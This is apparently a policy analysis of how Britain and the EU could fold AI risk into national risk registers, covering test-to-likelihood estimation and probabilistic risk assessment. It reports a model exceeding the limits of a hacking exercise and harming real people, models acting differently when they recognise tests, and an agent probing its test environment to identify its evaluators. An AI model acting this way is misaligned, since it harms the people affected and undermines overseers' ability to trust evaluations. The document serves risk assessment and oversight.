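### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these as risks that are specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through products and services built on the models. The risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

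The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce a risk. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A code of practice commits providers to using qualified outside evaluators and sending any available reports to the Commission's AI Office.

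British officials have no such powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AISI is not a regulator. AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or learning about incidents.

European governments also send the Commission summaries of their national risk assessments. Before the next round of assessments, the Commission could give each country a confidential summary of the evidence it receives about dangerous AI models. The countries would still have to estimate likelihood themselves, because a harm can be "reasonably foreseeable" whether its annual probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

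The EU also depends on others for much of its evidence, since most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. The European Commission plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, partly to provide early warnings.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. National risk assessors could use it as background reading for an expert workshop, so that specialists in water systems, medicine and AI start from the same evidence.

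Bengio and colleagues also define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The Cabinet Office's broader description would also cover an agent that escaped for a few hours before engineers stopped it.

Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their stricter sense. But their review covered evidence published before December 2025, and the incidents involving AI agents happened in the summer of 2026. National assessors using the review in late 2026 would need to check whether its authors still held that view.

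The review also includes four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Assessors could estimate the likelihood of the same emergency under each. If the four estimates were close, assessors would not need to settle the argument about how fast AI will improve. If the estimates were far apart, ministers would know that the score depended on the pace of AI progress.

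### From a capability to a likelihood

A test result alone is not enough to estimate how AI might change the chance of a biological attack within two years. AISI compared people without a scientific background who used AI with a similar group who used only the internet. The AI users had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable step-by-step laboratory instructions for a task involving viruses.

Odds are different from probabilities, so assessors need to know the success rate without AI to work out how much AI would raise it. If the rate was 10%, the odds were 1 to 9, and AI would change them to 4.7 to 9, a probability of about 34%. If the rate was 50%, AI would raise it to about 82%. The same finding could therefore mean that AI made success 3.4 times or only 1.6 times as likely.

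Assessors then have to judge whether the result would hold outside the study. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests often overstate how useful a system is because real tasks are more complicated. AISI thinks its tests may understate models' maximum capabilities, and has found that agents perform better with more computing power. So assessors don't know whether to adjust the result up or down. They also have to judge whether safeguards would stop a determined attacker, who could switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

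The remaining steps have little to do with the test. Intelligence agencies have to estimate how many groups will try, and biologists have to estimate how often a group with a workable plan would succeed at everything else. For small probabilities,

chance of an attack ≈ number of groups × chance of a workable plan × chance that everything else succeeds

The table uses invented figures for everything except the effect of AI on planning.

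| Assumption | Groups | Workable plan | Everything else | Chance within two years | British score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| AI improves planning | 5 | 34% | 1% | 1.7% | 3 |
| AI also attracts more groups | 20 | 34% | 1% | 6.6% | 4 |
| AI improves planning, but the other steps are harder | 5 | 34% | 0.1% | 0.17% | 1 |

The last three rows use the same test result, but their scores range from 1 to 4. A more precise test would hardly help, because the study's confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds would put the second row between about 1.2% and 2.3%, which is still a score of 3. Better intelligence about the groups, or better evidence about the laboratory work, could change the score much more.

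Results from tests of how agents behave can be even easier to misread, because they look like probabilities. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of an AISI hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in summer 2026 and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

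The 21% rate applies only to an unusual situation, in which the model had been told to hack something, had internet access, and was running without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Applying it to a million ordinary office tasks would wrongly predict 210,000 such incidents. To estimate a national likelihood, assessors would need to know how many real tasks resemble the test. The near-miss reporting that the Cabinet Office proposed in October could help with this.

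### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a systematic way to write such chains down. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo programme and is now common in the nuclear and chemical industries. Nuclear engineers use it to find and strengthen the weakest points in a power station.

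The AI version starts with two kinds of input. Assessors use theory and expert opinion to describe how a system might cause harm, and they collect evidence from tests, from examining the model's inner workings and from any earlier use of similar systems. They then work through these steps:

1. They look for hazards by going through the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect.
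2. They trace the ways in which these features could lead to harm, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
3. They break each scenario into parts and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, using reference examples and recording the evidence and assumptions.
4. They reconcile the theory with the test results.

A workbook combines the estimates into a "report card" with total risk levels, which a developer or regulator can compare with the risk it is willing to accept.

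For instance, assessors might worry that a system could gain unauthorised access to private information. They would list the possible routes, test which ones worked, and use both to estimate the risk. An official who disagrees with one assumption can change it and recalculate the total, which is an advantage over asking a panel for one overall probability, as the expert surveys did.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the method fits AI less well than it fits a power station. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers can divide an electricity network into generators, cables and transformers. The model can also fail in ways its designers never considered, and its behaviour may change after an update. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

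Wisakanto and colleagues suggest bands that span up to a factor of ten. Such broad bands are a sensible response to this uncertainty, but they don't match the British register, whose middle bands each span a factor of five. A result of 1–10% could score 3 or 4 on the register, so assessors would still have to choose between the two scores.

Assessors also have to combine the results for individual systems into a national result, because the country can face a fairly high risk even when every developer truthfully reports a low one. Suppose assessors gave each of 20 AI models a 0.1% annual chance of causing a national emergency. One model would have a 0.5% chance over five years and score 2. If the models failed independently, all 20 together would have a 9.5% chance and score 4.

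### When a model recognises the test

Assessors also have to consider whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, testers will see it break the rules 5% of the time. If it recognises nine tests in ten, they will see this only 1% of the time. The model would appear five times safer, though its behaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

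Tests can be hard to disguise. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out AISI's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Anthropic tries to measure the problem by examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, a gap that cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without such an estimate, an assessor can't use the 43% figure to correct a test result.

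The correction could even go in the other direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Believing it was in a test may have made the model more willing to do harm. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

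Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to treat the situation as simulated. An assessor could reasonably go further and give a bad result more weight than a good one, since a model might behave well only because it detected the test. This would raise risk estimates, though, so assessors should disclose this weighting and check the estimates against reports from real use.

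Better tests may take time to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the most urgent research needs, including evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. It also reports that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, which can make the results harder for people to verify.

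### The case for an entry in the main register

AISI shares its findings with government departments, but ambulance services and water companies also have to prepare. An entry in the National Risk Register would give these organisations a public scenario with planning assumptions, such as how many hospitals lose their records and for how long. Local resilience forums could adapt the scenario to their own areas and use it in exercises. A named owner would also be responsible for keeping the entry up to date.

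The strongest argument for putting AI risk in the main register is that good research on AI is of little use in an emergency if the people who respond have never seen it. A common format would also make ministers compare AI with pandemics and power cuts when they divide a budget.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI, and Good Ancestors has rated AI threats on scales adapted from the British ones. Both are steps towards a published entry with a score. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's view that the government should answer to Parliament for the risks it accepts also supports publishing one, since members can question a minister about a score they can see.

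### The case for a separate register

The British government keeps a separate AI risk register, which Jarvis pointed to when he answered that question. One argument for a separate register is that AI can advance quickly. AISI's estimate of how fast AI's hacking abilities were growing was out of date within three months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

Secrecy is another argument for assessing AI risk outside the register. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse, and developers might share less with the government if they expected it to publish what it learned.

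Both arguments are weaker than they look, because officials already keep a classified assessment behind the public register, and departments update it several times a year. The best reason for a separate register is that specialists need different methods. They may want to track 50 ways AI could fail, many of which they can describe but not yet score, while the main register has room for only one or two. Willis and colleagues avoided probabilities in their American assessment for a similar reason.

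However, a separate register may not oblige anyone to act. If AI specialists conclude that hospitals are unprepared, the health department can treat that as advice. Hilton found that nobody at the centre of government could make departments write adequate plans, so an entry in the main register creates no strict duty either, but it does identify a department that has to explain itself if it has no plan.

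### How the two could be linked

Britain could keep its AI register and add one or two of its scenarios to the main register. Specialists would continue to track many possible AI failures, but the main register would include an AI failure only if it could become a national emergency and would need a different response from existing risks.

Somebody would then have to turn test results into likelihoods, perhaps a small team with members from AISI, the intelligence agencies and the services most likely to be affected. For each scenario, the team would write down the chain from the test result to the harm, as Wisakanto and colleagues suggest, and mark which figures came from measurements and which from judgement. The owner of the main entry would receive a likelihood range and a confidence rating, while the sensitive details stayed in the AI register.

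Information should also go from risk owners to AISI. If the chain for a power cut depended on whether an agent could take over a certain kind of control system, the owner could ask AISI to test that. Otherwise, AISI may measure abilities that have little effect on the score while an important step remains a guess.

The two registers could still diverge as models changed. To prevent this, the government could require a review whenever the specialists changed an estimate by a factor of five, which is about the width of one British likelihood band. The owner of the main entry would have a month to change the score or record a reason for keeping it.
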